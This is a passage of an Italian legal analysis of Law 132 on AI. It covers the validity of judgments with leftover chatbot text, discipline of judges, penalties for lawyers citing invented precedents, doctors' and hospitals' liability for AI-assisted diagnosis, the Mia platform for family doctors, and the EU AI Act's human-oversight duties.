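Reasons can also be merely apparent, meaning that a reader cannot tell from the text why the judge decided as they did. AteneoWeb's *Motivazione della sentenza* (2025) reports that the Court of Cassation restated this defect, for both civil and tax cases, in order no. 24296 of 1 September 2025. Chatbots can produce such text, for example a paragraph that recites the general law on building defects and concludes that Carla's claim is "therefore well founded" without mentioning the engineer. But the test concerns the paragraph's content, regardless of who or what wrote it. To apply the test in Oristano, a court would cross out the leftover phrase, and the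 reasons would be real if the remaining text explained the decision.

Older case law supports the same conclusion. In 2015 the Joint Sections of the Court of Cassation, its most authoritative panel, held in judgment no. 642 that a judge may adopt the text of one party's pleading as the reasons for a judgment. The judgment is valid as long as the reasons are clear, complete and attributable to the judge, who need not be original. If a judge may copy the winner's lawyer, copying a chatbot seems no worse in itself. One fair objection is that the losing party had a chance to read and answer the winner's pleading, while no one could answer the chatbot's text before the judgment, though the loser can still do so on appeal.

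The remaining possible defect is that the judge did not make the decision. This is the defect that matches Article 15, and an appellant could argue that a judge's decision is indispensable to the purpose of a judgment. The argument is sound in principle, but it failed in Cagliari for lack of evidence and will probably fail in most other cases for the same reason.

The Code expressly addresses one defect of authorship, the absence of the judge's signature, but civil procedure has no comparable mechanism for checking that the judge who signed also made the decision. An unsigned judgment remains defective even if nobody appeals in time, and an appeal court that finds the signature missing must send the case back to the first judge. For most other defects, including missing reasons, the appeal court decides the dispute itself. So if the Cagliari court had found the Oristano reasons void, it would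 normally have written new ones, and the appellant could still have lost.

A chatbot's factual errors are easier to challenge. If it invents a payment and the judge relies on it, the losing party can appeal on the ground that the case file contains no such payment. An invented precedent may not be enough to overturn a judgment, because the Court of Cassation can correct faulty legal reasoning and leave the outcome unchanged if the law supports it. In both cases, the appellant can show the mistake without mentioning the AI, which is relevant only as an explanation of how the mistake happened.

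### The request to the Joint Sections

The Court of Cassation has had one opportunity to give general guidance, but postponed doing so. On 28 October 2026, its First Civil Section issued order no. 27957 in a dispute between several private individuals and the Metropolitan City of Catania. According to Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi*, the individuals lost before the Catania Court of Appeal in 2021 and appealed to the Court of Cassation. They also asked the Court of Appeal to revoke its own judgment, an extraordinary remedy for flaws such as a plain factual oversight. The Court of Appeal refused in a second judgment in 2025, which they also appealed.

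In a brief for the earlier appeal, they asked the Court of Cassation to join the two cases and to refer a question to the Joint Sections, which settle conflicts between the court's panels and decide issues of special importance. The question concerned the dangers of using AI software to draft and prepare judicial rulings.

The court adjourned the case so that it could hear the two appeals together. It made no finding that any Catania judge had used AI, and it took no position on whether such use is lawful. It also did not decide the request for a referral.

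The dates suggest that the request may have little to do with the judgment under appeal. The judgment at issue in the earlier appeal dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot is very unlikely to have drafted it. The 2025 judgment is a more plausible candidate, and joining the appeals brings it into the same hearing. Even so, the appellants would need some evidence that AI played a part, or the Joint Sections would be answering a hypothetical question. The Oristano judgment would have been a much better case for raising the question, because its text plainly shows the use of AI.

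### Disciplining the judge

A leftover chatbot phrase is much better evidence in disciplinary proceedings, which concern the judge's conduct, than in an appeal, which concerns the judgment's validity. For ordinary judges, the Minister of Justice and the prosecutor general at the Court of Cassation bring disciplinary cases, and a section of the CSM decides them. Sanlorenzo, an advocate general in that prosecutor's office, has examined which existing offences could cover a judge's use of AI. The disciplinary judges had not ruled on the matter when she wrote, and they appear not to have done so by early December 2026.

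Sanlorenzo's main candidate is the offence of unduly entrusting one's own tasks to "others". The CSM has applied it to judges who let assistants draft their rulings and then failed to check the content, or who gave no instructions beforehand. She thinks "others" is broad enough to include an AI system. She also considers writing the reasons to be one of the judge's own tasks, even when the judge has already decided the case. On this view, the Oristano judge could have committed the offence by leaving one chatbot-written paragraph unchecked, even though the judge had personally decided every point in it.

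Sanlorenzo's reading seems the better one, because the fault in the decisions on assistants was the judge's failure to direct and check the work, and that failure is the same whether a trainee or a program did the drafting. The reading is still open to objection. Disciplinary law lists its offences exhaustively, which is a reason not to stretch their wording, and "others" most naturally means other people. A chatbot could equally count as a tool, like a book of model judgments.

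Giving merely apparent reasons is also a disciplinary offence, and the CSM has long experience with judges who copy and paste. It tolerates copying if the judge shows a minimum of critical thought and the reader can make out an independent evaluation, even a brief one, but it punishes judges who simply transcribe. In Sanlorenzo's view, a judge who asks a chatbot for the answer and pastes it in commits this offence.

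Sanlorenzo also considers the offence of seriously breaking the law through inexcusable ignorance or negligence. In 2025 the Joint Sections confirmed (no. 29201) that the outcome of an appeal is irrelevant to this offence, because discipline concerns the judge's conduct, not the correctness of the ruling. The decision in Cagliari therefore does not protect the Oristano judge. She adds that a breach of Article 15 may be a disciplinary matter in itself. If the CSM agrees, the article will carry a sanction, although Parliament did not include one.

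Two further offences could be proved without establishing who decided the case. One is serious or repeated disregard of directives on the courts' organisation and IT services. The CSM's recommendations are only guidance, but Sanlorenzo thinks that ignoring their explicit bans, such as the one on unauthorised systems, could amount to this offence. The other is seriously improper conduct towards the parties, which might include entering their personal data into a public chatbot. These offences are the easiest for a prosecutor to pursue, since a chatbot phrase left in a judgment suggests that the judge used a tool, and the remaining question is whether the judge had permission to use it. They also have the least to do with Article 15, because a judge who delegated everything to the Ministry's own Copilot would commit neither.

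In June 2026 *Il Fatto Quotidiano* announced an "iron fist" from the Court of Cassation and the CSM against those who copy without checking. The text of the article, excerpted in Zazoom's *Sentenze scritte con l'aiuto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), is milder. It cites a case in Messina as proof that invented precedents now reach judges' decisions as well as lawyers' briefs. It says the Court and the CSM are beginning to deal with the problem and accept AI's errors neither as an excuse nor as a mitigating factor, but it names no judge who had been punished. An earlier article in *Il Giornale* had complained that the CSM was doing nothing about a judge whom the Court of Cassation suspected of writing a judgment with AI.

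The two newspapers' accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Court of Cassation can overturn a judgment as soon as it finds an invented precedent, whereas disciplinary action requires someone to bring a case and prove an offence. The disciplinary section does convict. CSM's *Analisi statistica delle sentenze* counts 199 disciplinary judgments from February 2023 to December 2025, with 82 convictions and 94 acquittals. AI cases are probably absent because the problem is new and people can rarely detect it.

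Sanlorenzo's list of offences does not apply directly to the Palermo judge, because tax judges answer to the Consiglio di Presidenza della Giustizia Tributaria under a separate statute. That council is more tolerant of AI drafting, so it might be harder to treat a copy-editing request as misconduct, but failing to read the result would be just as hard to defend.

Disciplining the judge would not help the person who lost the case. Sanlorenzo points out that a sanction affects only the judge's employment, and that the parties' legal remedies are appeals and claims for damages.

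### Lawyers who did the same thing

Courts have been much quicker to act against lawyers. In the closest parallel to Oristano, a case in Verona, a debtor's written challenge to a payment demand contained a chatbot's offer to insert a passage into a complete document, ending "Let me know". Maglione reports in *AI's chance for efficiency but results must be verified* that the court, in its judgment of 10 February 2026, took this as a clear sign of "insufficiently controlled" use of AI and imposed a financial penalty. The court could rely on the phrase without finding out what the lawyer had typed because it was assessing control over the use of AI, whereas the Cagliari court was asking who had made a decision.

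Maglione describes several other cases. In judgment no. 2120 of 16 September 2025, the Turin court ruled on a claim drafted with AI, a "patchwork" of abstract citations, mostly irrelevant and in no logical order. The court found bad faith or at least gross negligence, and ordered the claimant to pay one sum to the defendants and another to the state fund for fines. In early 2026, courts in Syracuse and Mantua penalised parties for citing rulings that did not exist or that concerned unrelated matters. One case with four invented judgments resulted in a bill of €30,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Quattro sentenze fantasma e un conto da 30.000 euro*.

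The courts have not punished every lapse. In March 2025 the Florence court criticised a lawyer whose associate had obtained citations to non-existent rulings from ChatGPT, but imposed no penalty. The lawyer had not known about the ChatGPT search, and the citations only supported an argument the defence was already making.

Judgment no. 23006 of 2026 appears to be the Court of Cassation's June ruling on invented precedents. The case began with a request to revoke a demolition order. A lower court had rejected the request partly because the name on the lawyer's appointment did not match the municipal register. The Court of Cassation considered this too strict, since small inaccuracies do not invalidate a document if the rest of the file makes clear who the person is. It was severe, however, about the lawyer's use of AI. Studio Cataldi's *Ľutilizzo incontrollato dell'intelligenza artificiale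 al vaglio della Cassazione* reports that the court treated the failure to check the output as an aggravated form of fault, which affected the fine.

The two halves of that judgment help to explain the Oristano result. A leftover phrase in a judgment, like the wrong name on the form, is embarrassing but leaves the substance intact. Unchecked reasoning resembles the invented precedents. The Cagliari court could see the leftover phrase in the text, but not whether anyone had checked the reasoning.

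The contrast between judges and lawyers is partly justified. A penalty for careless litigation punishes conduct, so it should be compared with judicial discipline, not with the annulment of a judgment that may have been correct. Annulling a sound judgment to punish the judge would mainly hurt the party who rightly won. But a disparity remains even when the comparison is with discipline, since courts have repeatedly penalised unchecked AI text in lawyers' documents and no judge is known to have received a disciplinary sanction for it. Lawyers also have to disclose their use of AI to clients, while judges do not have to disclose theirs.

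Penalties described as falling on lawyers tend to fall on their clients. The Turin court ordered the claimant to pay because the rule on abusive litigation applies to the losing party. In criminal cases, too, the private party who brought an inadmissible appeal pays the fine. The client can then sue the lawyer, but this requires a separate case and another lawyer. In October 2025, the Milan administrative court acted against a lawyer directly, reporting him to the bar association after AI had supplied him with irrelevant rulings.

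A litigant also bears the initial expense of a judge's mistake, because correcting it requires an appeal. Afterwards, a 1988 law allows the litigant to claim damages from the State if the judge was grossly negligent, for example by relying on a fact that the file plainly rules out. The State can recover part of the money from the judge. The law could cover a judgment that relied on a payment invented by a chatbot. It does not normally cover how a judge interprets the law or weighs the evidence, because it protects those activities to keep judges independent. Article 15 reserves the same activities to the judge, so a party who suspects that a chatbot weighed the evidence will find it very hard to obtain compensation unless the judgment contains an obvious factual error.

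## Doctors under Article 7

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can obtain compensation much more easily than a litigant harmed by a wrong judgment. Italian law protects judges, but not doctors, from liability for how they weigh evidence, and it makes hospitals pay for their doctors' mistakes. Italy already had detailed rules on medical liability when it adopted Article 7 of Law 132, which leaves the clinical decision to the doctor.

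### Fairness, reliability and the right to know

The reservation takes up one of the article's six paragraphs. Two others set out aims, such as better care and more independence for people with disabilities. The remaining three give patients more definite protections.

Paragraph 2 forbids using AI to select patients or limit their access to care by discriminatory criteria. Ranking patients by urgency remains lawful, but it is unlawful to rank women's chest pain lower because the program was trained mainly on men's heart attacks.

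Paragraph 6 requires AI systems in health care, and the data they use, to be reliable, periodically checked and up to date. It does not specify who must check them. A family doctor cannot test a radiology program, so the duty can sensibly fall only on the manufacturer and on the hospital or health authority that runs the software. Paragraph 6 may protect patients more than reserving the final decision to doctors does, because a proper check can remove an error before any doctor has to notice it.

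Paragraph 3 gives patients the right to know that AI is in use, but does not specify who must tell them, when, or in how much detail. The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica's *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an opinion by the government's bioethics advisers, tries to fill this gap. It recommends telling patients, at a minimum, that the doctor is using AI, what part it plays in the diagnosis or treatment, and that its results are probabilistic and can be wrong.

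The committee would also require specific consent when AI supports a diagnosis, because the technology then enters the clinical decision. When AI only monitors or supplements a treatment, consent to the treatment as a whole would be enough. The specific consent requirement goes beyond paragraph 3, which gives patients a right to information but not a right to refuse. It would also be awkward in practice, because many scanners now have AI built in and a patient who said no might need a different machine or hospital.

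The committee concedes that consent forms are sometimes incomplete, unintelligible or too long, and adding another signature is unlikely to improve them. A doctor can cover all three points in two sentences: "The software marked this spot as a possible tumour. It is often wrong about spots like this, but I'd like another scan."

The committee thinks doctors need to know how reliable a system is, where it stops being reliable, and which clinical reasons support its recommendation, but do not have to explain the algorithm itself. The committee also wants manufacturers to disclose who trained a system and on what data, since commercial interests can influence the choice of data.

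### Nurses, dentists and triage software

The reservation covers doctors but not nurses, so its limits are clearest in emergency departments, where nurses normally decide how urgently each patient needs a doctor.

Suppose Lucia, who is 61, arrives at the emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. A program proposes a low-priority code, a nurse confirms it without a doctor being involved, and Lucia spends three hours in the waiting room while having a heart attack. The better reading of Article 7(5) is that triage falls outside the reservation. Read literally, the provision might mean that a doctor should have set the code, but it is hard to believe that Parliament meant to abolish triage by nurses in half a sentence.

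On that reading, Article 7(5) would not stop a hospital from letting software assign the codes on its own. Patients would still have some protection, because data protection law restricts fully automated decisions of this kind and the EU AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk. But the Italian rule would not cover triage, where a wrong output can do a great deal of harm. Nurses, like doctors, can be prosecuted for clinical errors, because the criminal provisions apply to all health professions.

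More oddly, Article 7 also omits dentists, who have been a separate profession in Italy since 1985. Its wording does not strictly cover a dentist who uses AI to read an X-ray, though a court would probably extend the rule to them. The doctors' federation, which represents both professions, also sent its circular on Article 7 to the heads of the dental registers, but did not comment on whether the article covers dentists.

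That circular gives little practical guidance. Apart from the heading "medical act", FNOMCeO mostly reproduced Parliament's briefing on the law. It gave no advice on what to write in the record when a doctor disagrees with the software, or on who is liable. The federation's view is easier to infer from the bioethics opinion, which its delegate endorsed, although he had no vote on it. According to the opinion, a medical act is always a human act, but the individual doctor should not bear the whole liability.

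### Mia, the platform for family doctors

Article 10 gives a legal basis to a national AI platform for care outside hospitals. AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, owns and runs it. The platform is called Mia, short for medicine and artificial intelligence, and the company BV Tech won the €8.3 million tender to build and manage it (Bartoloni, *Artificial intelligence lands in family doctors' offices*). The money comes from Italy's EU-funded recovery plan, which set aside €50 million for this line of investment, according to slides by Delfrate (2025).

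A doctor types a question into Mia on a computer or in an app. The program searches a closed collection of approved documents, such as clinical guidelines, care protocols and scientific papers, and a language model writes an answer from the passages it finds. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The family doctors' union FIMMG adds in *L'IA al fianco dei medici di famiglia* that the answers come with sources the doctor can check.

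The trial covers three uses. For basic diagnosis, Mia suggests possible conditions, tests and a first treatment. For chronic illness, it helps the doctor follow a patient over time. For prevention, it helps identify people who qualify for screening or vaccination.

A doctor might ask which drug to start for a 72-year-old with newly diagnosed diabetes. Mia could cite a guideline that recommends metformin. If the doctor did not mention that the patient's kidneys are failing, the answer may be dangerous even though it summarizes the guideline accurately. The doctor has to supply the missing fact or notice that it matters. Reserving the final decision to the doctor is useful in a case like this because the doctor has information the program lacks and can open the source to see whether it covers kidney disease.

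Mia seems to have little information about individual patients. In Piacenza it will not receive data that identify them, according to Libertà's *L'intelligenza artificiale entra in ambulatorio* (2026). The trial agreement in Regione Piemonte's *Deliberazione della Giunta Regionale 29 dicembre 2025, n. 15-2114* (2025) covers only the participating doctors' personal data and leaves any clinical content to AGENAS under national rules. This is good for privacy, but it is hard to see how the platform could select patients for screening or follow a chronic illness without patient records.

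### Why the suggestions are "non-binding"

Article 10 describes the platform's suggestions as non-binding for health professionals in general, and again for doctors. No rule obliges a doctor to follow them or to give reasons for ignoring them. The Region of Umbria goes further and presents Mia as an advanced search engine that leaves the doctor the greatest possible autonomy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Umbria*.

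Comparing Mia to a search engine understates what it can do. It can propose alternative diagnoses, and AGENAS planned to have it certified as a medical device, which a library of guidelines would not need.

The label also obscures a legal complication, because Mia's suggestions have no legal force themselves but can refer to guidelines that do. Law 24 of 2017, on medical liability, requires health professionals to follow officially published guidelines unless the particular case calls for something else. If Mia quotes such a guideline accurately, a doctor who rejects the suggestion still needs a clinical reason to depart from the guideline. If Mia misquotes it, a doctor who follows the misquotation has departed from the guideline.

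Doctors in the trial may reject the platform's suggestions, but they must use the platform. The agreement requires each volunteer to reach a minimum number of log-ins or functions used, attend training and fill in questionnaires. AGENAS must assess satisfaction and benefit every three months. The agreement does not mention any measure of how often doctors spot a wrong suggestion, though AGENAS may have included one in the separate protocol that sets the indicators. That would be the most useful result for judging the rule that reserves the final decision to doctors.

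Article 10 also provides for a third service, left out of the trial, in which the platform helps the public gain access to community health centres with no professional in between. A program that tells people which service to use, or how soon, would be doing something close to triage before any doctor is involved. The article does not describe this advice as non-binding, and a patient is much less likely than a doctor to overrule it.

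### A trial behind schedule

Under the Piedmont agreement, the trial was to run for twelve months from 1 January 2026 with at least 1,500 volunteer doctors. AGENAS committed to having at least 70% of the participants trained before the trial began. Bartoloni reported plans to add 3,000 doctors in 2027, then another 7,500 and finally another 15,000.

The regions have moved more slowly. In Umbria, about 60 family doctors attended the first training session on 16 September 2026, when the trial should have been in its ninth month. Umbria 24's *Sanità, in Umbria la sperimentazione della piattaforma di intelligenza artificiale 'Mia'* (2026) reports that they worked through practical cases and tried the dictation function. Corriere Romagna's *Emilia-Romagna, intelligenza artificiale a supporto delle decisioni dei medici* reports that Emilia-Romagna is contributing 134 doctors. The eight in Piacenza,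 however, will start only in January 2027 and continue for 18 months.

As of early December 2026, AGENAS does not appear to have published results or announced that Mia has its medical device certificate. FIMMG lists benefits such as faster routine diagnosis, better prescribing and fewer avoidable hospital stays, but these are still expectations. It is unclear who will pay for wider use once the recovery money runs out, because Article 10 rules out new public spending.

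Almost half of family doctors say they use AI, often general-purpose platforms they have found themselves, according to Adnkronos' *Ai in sanità, Mosti (Gimbe)*. The figure warrants caution because "using AI" could mean drafting a letter or diagnosing a rash. Other figures on Italian doctors' use of AI in 2025 and 2026 seem scarce.

If the figure is roughly right, ordinary chatbots are a bigger test of Article 7 than Mia. The reservation applies to them in full, but the safeguards around it barely work. Nobody periodically checks that the chatbot on a doctor's phone is reliable for medical questions, and the patient will learn that the doctor used it only if the doctor says so.

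### A radiologist accepts a wrong reading

An invented case shows how liability works. Paolo, a 63-year-old former smoker with a persistent cough, has a chest X-ray at a public hospital. The film shows a 15-millimetre nodule, partly hidden behind the collarbone. A program reads the film first and marks it "normal". The radiologist agrees and signs the report. Ten months later another hospital finds lung cancer that has spread.

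A prosecutor could charge the radiologist with negligent injury. The radiologist's main protection is Article 590-sexies of the Criminal Code, which Law 24/2017 introduced. It exempts health professionals from punishment for death or injury caused by lack of skill (*imperizia*) if they followed official guidelines that suited the case, or recognised good practice where no guideline exists. In 2018 the Joint Sections of the Court of Cassation (no. 8770) narrowed this protection to slight errors in carrying out the right recommendations.

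The exemption does not cover carelessness, so the outcome depends on what the radiologist did before signing. If they glanced at the film for five seconds because the screen showed "normal", that is negligence, and they can be punished even if the fault was slight. If they studied the film and mistook the nodule for the shadow of a bone, that looks more like lack of skill. They may escape punishment if they followed the relevant guideline, for example by comparing the film with earlier ones.

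Agreeing with the program does not count as following a guideline, because official guidelines are recommendations written by accredited bodies and published by the national health institute, the Istituto Superiore di Sanità. If a guideline recommended AI as a second reader, following it would help the radiologist only if they had done the first reading themselves. Under Article 7(5), the radiologist also cannot use the excuse that the program made the diagnosis.

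The prosecutor must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented the harm, which is difficult with cancer. Many cases like Paolo's would fail on this point, whatever the radiologist did with the software.

Parliament may soon widen the exemption. A bill before it would extend the exemption to other kinds of slight fault, provided the professional followed suitable guidelines or good practice, according to NT+ Diritto's *Responsabilità medica solo per colpa grave, verso l'estensione dello scudo penale*. Quotidiano Sanità's *Professioni sanitarie. La Camera approva il Ddl delega* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Deputies approved the bill in October 2026 and sent it to the Senate. SMI, a doctors' union, called the bill a missed opportunity and wanted stronger action on criminal liability, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Smi* (2026).

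If the bill becomes law, a radiologist who looked at Paolo's film a little too quickly might no longer face punishment. One who did not look at all still should, since that could hardly count as slight fault. The reform would make Article 7(5) less threatening to doctors but also weaken one of their reasons to double-check the software.

### A radiologist rejects a correct warning

Now suppose the program marks the nodule, but the radiologist takes it for a blood vessel, dismisses the warning and reports the film as normal. Paolo suffers the same harm.

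The correct warning makes this case look worse for the radiologist, but rejecting a warning is not a fault in itself. If the program marked 100 films a month at this hospital and ten showed a real nodule, a good radiologist would have to overrule it 90 times. Paolo's lawyer will naturally talk about this correct warning, but the court has to ask whether a competent radiologist, looking at the film without knowing what happened later, would have ordered a CT scan.

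Whether a radiologist is liable for dismissing a software warning may depend on their notes. A note such as "Marked area matches a vessel visible on the 2024 film, unchanged" is a strong defence, even if it turns out to be mistaken. An empty field beside a dismissed warning suggests that nobody considered it. The law does not require such a note, but a doctor who rejects the software's warning would be wise to write one.

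Article 7(5) helps the radiologist here because it leaves the decision to the doctor. Departing from the program therefore breaches no duty, and the hospital cannot discipline its staff merely for disagreeing with the program. Doctors have good reason to value this protection, though it gets less attention than the blame that comes with making the decision.

The risks of agreeing and disagreeing are still unequal. A radiologist who wrongly accepts "normal" can point out that the software missed the nodule too, but one who wrongly rejects a warning has no such defence. The doctor is safest ordering a CT scan for all 100 marked films, including the 90 with nothing wrong. The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica fears this kind of defensive medicine, with its unnecessary tests, higher costs and longer waiting lists. It also fears that doctors will use AI as a shield and hand over judgements they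 should make themselves. Paolo's two radiologists could easily be the same person, who accepts the reassuring results and orders a scan after every warning.

### What the hospital and the manufacturer answer for

Paolo would most naturally seek compensation from the hospital. Under Law 24/2017, a hospital is liable in contract for the faults of its staff. Paolo must show that the missed diagnosis probably made his condition worse. The hospital must then prove that it treated him properly or that the harm came from a cause outside its control. He can also sue the radiologist, but would have to prove that the radiologist was at fault. The same contractual rule covers doctors who work under agreements with the national health service, so a local health authority can be liable for a family doctor who follows a bad suggestion from Mia.

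The hospital is liable for the radiologist's errors, so it gains nothing from showing that the radiologist made the decision. It can recover money from the radiologist only in cases of intent or gross negligence, and the law caps the amount. An employed doctor who makes the final decision therefore faces limited financial risk. A private doctor whom the patient chose and paid is more exposed, because that doctor has a contract with the patient.

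A hospital can also be at fault in its own right. It may have installed the program without trying it on its own X-ray machines, ignored an update, or failed to warn staff that the program performs badly on films from portable equipment. Paolo can judge these failures against the standard in paragraph 6 of Article 7. He could also complain about the pace of work. A radiologist who must report 40 films an hour has 90 seconds for each, and a court might reasonably conclude that the hospital made careful checking impossible.

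The manufacturer is liable for defects even if it was not careless. Missing one nodule does not make the program defective. If the instructions say that it finds 90 nodules in 100, the hospital should expect it to miss about ten. The program is much easier to call defective if it finds only 70 in 100 on this hospital's type of scanner and the instructions do not mention this.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether software on its own is a "product" under these rules. A new EU directive expressly includes it and makes defects in complex technology easier to prove. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so Paolo's X-ray falls under the older rules.

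A manufacturer will argue that its program only supports the doctor, who should have caught the mistake. Article 7(5) makes this argument sound more convincing, but it is weaker than it sounds because, under EU product liability law, a manufacturer whose defective product injured someone cannot pay that person less on the grounds that somebody else also contributed. Even so, Paolo has little reason to start a technical dispute about software when he can sue the hospital. The manufacturer is more likely to face a claim from the hospital, which can afford experts and may have the logs.

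### The profession's case for the rule

Doctors defend reserving final decisions to them as a matter of care as well as status. *Intelligenza artificiale in ambulatorio, quali limiti legali?* (Quotidiano Sanità, 2026) reports the view of the association AME that AI will not replace doctors but that they must learn to work with it. The bioethics committee argues that AI supplies data, which a person has to connect with the patient's history, fears and circumstances before explaining the result. The committee is most concerned about mental health, where it regards the relationship with the therapist as part of the treatment.

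This defence is convincing for decisions such as whether a frail patient should have chemotherapy, where two people with the same scan may reasonably want different things. It is less convincing for finding a nodule on a film. Whether the nodule is there does not depend on Paolo's preferences, and he wants whichever combination of doctor and software misses the fewest nodules. A rule about who decides cannot identify that combination, but experiments on doctors who work with AI advice can test for it.

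Buzi (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale e pratica medica*, describes a change that makes the doctor's position harder. Traditional medicine works back from symptoms, whether reported by the patient or found on examination, to the cause of the illness, while AI introduces a method based on correlations in large datasets. When a program marks a film "normal", a radiologist can't challenge its reasoning step by step, as they could a colleague's, and may be able to check the result only by reading the whole film again.

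Critics can accept that a human should decide and still object that Article 7 gives that human too little help, since it guarantees a radiologist neither time nor information about the program's errors. The bioethics committee agrees with much of this criticism. It wants legislation that divides responsibility among developers, manufacturers, health institutions and doctors, and it rejects the idea that liability must end with the individual professional.

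FNOMCeO's delegate could consistently endorse that opinion after the federation had welcomed Article 7 into the "medical act", because a profession can claim the power to decide and also ask that liability match its members' actual control. Parliament has granted the power but has not yet settled how responsibility is divided. For now, the reservation protects doctors' authority quite well but patients only indirectly. Paolo's compensation depends mainly on the 2017 law, and his safety depends on whether somebody tested the program and gave the radiologist time to look.

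### No judgment yet

As of early December 2026, no Italian court appears to have published a judgment applying Article 7 to a clinical error. This is unsurprising, because the article has been in force for little more than a year, an error like Paolo's may take months to come to light, and Law 24/2017 requires claimants to attempt mediation or obtain an expert assessment before a full trial.

If a patient sues over a scan that a radiologist read with the help of software, the expert will want to know what the program showed the radiologist, which version was running, and how long the scan was open on the screen. Article 7 does not oblige the hospital to keep any of this. Patients are still better placed than people who challenge a court judgment, because the Court of Cassation has long held that gaps in a medical record should not count against the patient, and the hospital has to prove that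 its care was proper. If the courts treat the software's output as part of the medical record, a hospital that deletes it will make its own defence harder.

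## European oversight duties and Italy's 2026 implementing decree

Under Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, Paolo's hospital would have to keep a record of what the program showed his radiologist, at least for a time. Article 7 of Law 132 has no such requirement. The software company would have to build a program that a radiologist can sensibly contradict, and the hospital would have to choose overseers with the training and authority to contradict it. These duties cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet.

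### A system that people can overrule

Article 14 requires the provider of a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. It can build safeguards into the product, such as a display of how uncertain each result is, or specify measures for the customer to take, such as a second reading of certain X-rays.

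The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions (Paolo's radiologist should know if the program often misses nodules behind the collarbone);
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly ("normal" might mean only that the program found nothing larger than two centimetres);
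- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Italian articles imply only the power to reject the output, not the understanding that a careful check needs.

Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to do these things. A provider that gives a radiologist an excellent screen has complied even if the radiologist confirms forty films without looking at any of them. The duty on automation bias is especially easy to satisfy formally, because a printed warning might be enough, whether or not it changes what anyone does.

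The Act prescribes a specific oversight step only for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national law can waive this for police and border work. The Act has no similar rule for diagnoses, court judgments or refusals of benefits.

### What the organisation owes the overseer

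The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

Authority depends on what an officer can do in practice. An officer who can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a manager's permission to reverse it does not really have authority. The meaning of support is less clear. Time is its most obvious form, and an officer with less than three minutes per file could argue that the office provides no support. The office would reply that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. The officer has the better argument, because training and authority are of little use without enough time to read the file.

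Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Paolo's cancer was discovered after ten months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted them. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and six months is hard to defend for a program that looks for tumours. Even complete logs might not settle who was at fault, because the Act requires them to show who checked a result only for remote biometric identification.

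Further duties apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in courts and public benefits. The deployer must tell people that a high-risk system is making or helping to make a decision about them. Article 15 of the Italian law does not entitle litigants to this notice. Before first using most of these systems, a public body must also assess their effect on fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work.

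### Which uses are high-risk

In the courts, Annex III covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The Act's preamble excludes AI used for purely ancillary work, such as communication between staff or removing names from judgments.

In public services, Annex III covers AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, including health care, or that helps to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A disability allowance clearly qualifies. The baker's grant for a new refrigerator probably does not, so the European duties could fail to cover the program that misread her invoice. Article 14 of Law 132 covers both the allowance and the grant. Annex III also lists emergency triage, so it covers the program that proposed Lucia's code.

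Medical AI is high-risk under a separate rule if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by an outside body. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Paolo's program would therefore be high-risk, and Mia probably would be too once it is certified. An ordinary chatbot on a doctor's phone would not be, because its maker does not intend it for medical use.

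The intended purpose is therefore very important, and an organisation can change it. If the Ministry of Justice used a general assistant such as Copilot for a high-risk task, the Act could treat the Ministry as the provider, with all a provider's duties. The original supplier would normally have to hand over technical documentation and explain known failures, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The Ministry could then be responsible for the design of a system it cannot inspect.

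### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type, or by improving work that a person has already finished, such as by editing the style of a judge's reasons. It can also qualify by detecting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a person's assessment, or by doing a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing a file or translating a document.

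A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. A program that predicts which benefit applicants are likely to cheat is therefore high-risk, even if officials use its score only to decide whose file to read first.

In Carla's case, a tool that translates the engineer's report would be exempt. A tool that lists what the builder does and does not dispute is much harder to classify, because its wording can affect what the judge checks. It falls into the "grey area" the CSM acknowledged.

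The provider makes the initial classification, documents it, and registers the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form, so providers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system exempt. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but Carla's lawyer would find in the database only which condition the provider relies on.

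The AI Act's exemption fits awkwardly with the Italian approach. Law 132 accepts preparatory use because a person still decides, while the AI Act exempts much of the same work from its oversight duties because the risk seems low. Yet the baker lost her grant through a preparatory task, reading a date. The exemption is reasonable for translation and filing, but poorly suited to any step that supplies a fact nobody checks again.

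The exemption does not cover medical devices, for which the Omnibus provides a different kind of relief. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that certain duties on high-risk products can be limited. Duties under Article 14, among others, may be limited, but not those under Article 26. A manufacturer might therefore face lighter design rules on oversight, while the hospital would still have to appoint a competent overseer.

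### December 2027, August 2028 and August 2030

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged and moved their dates:

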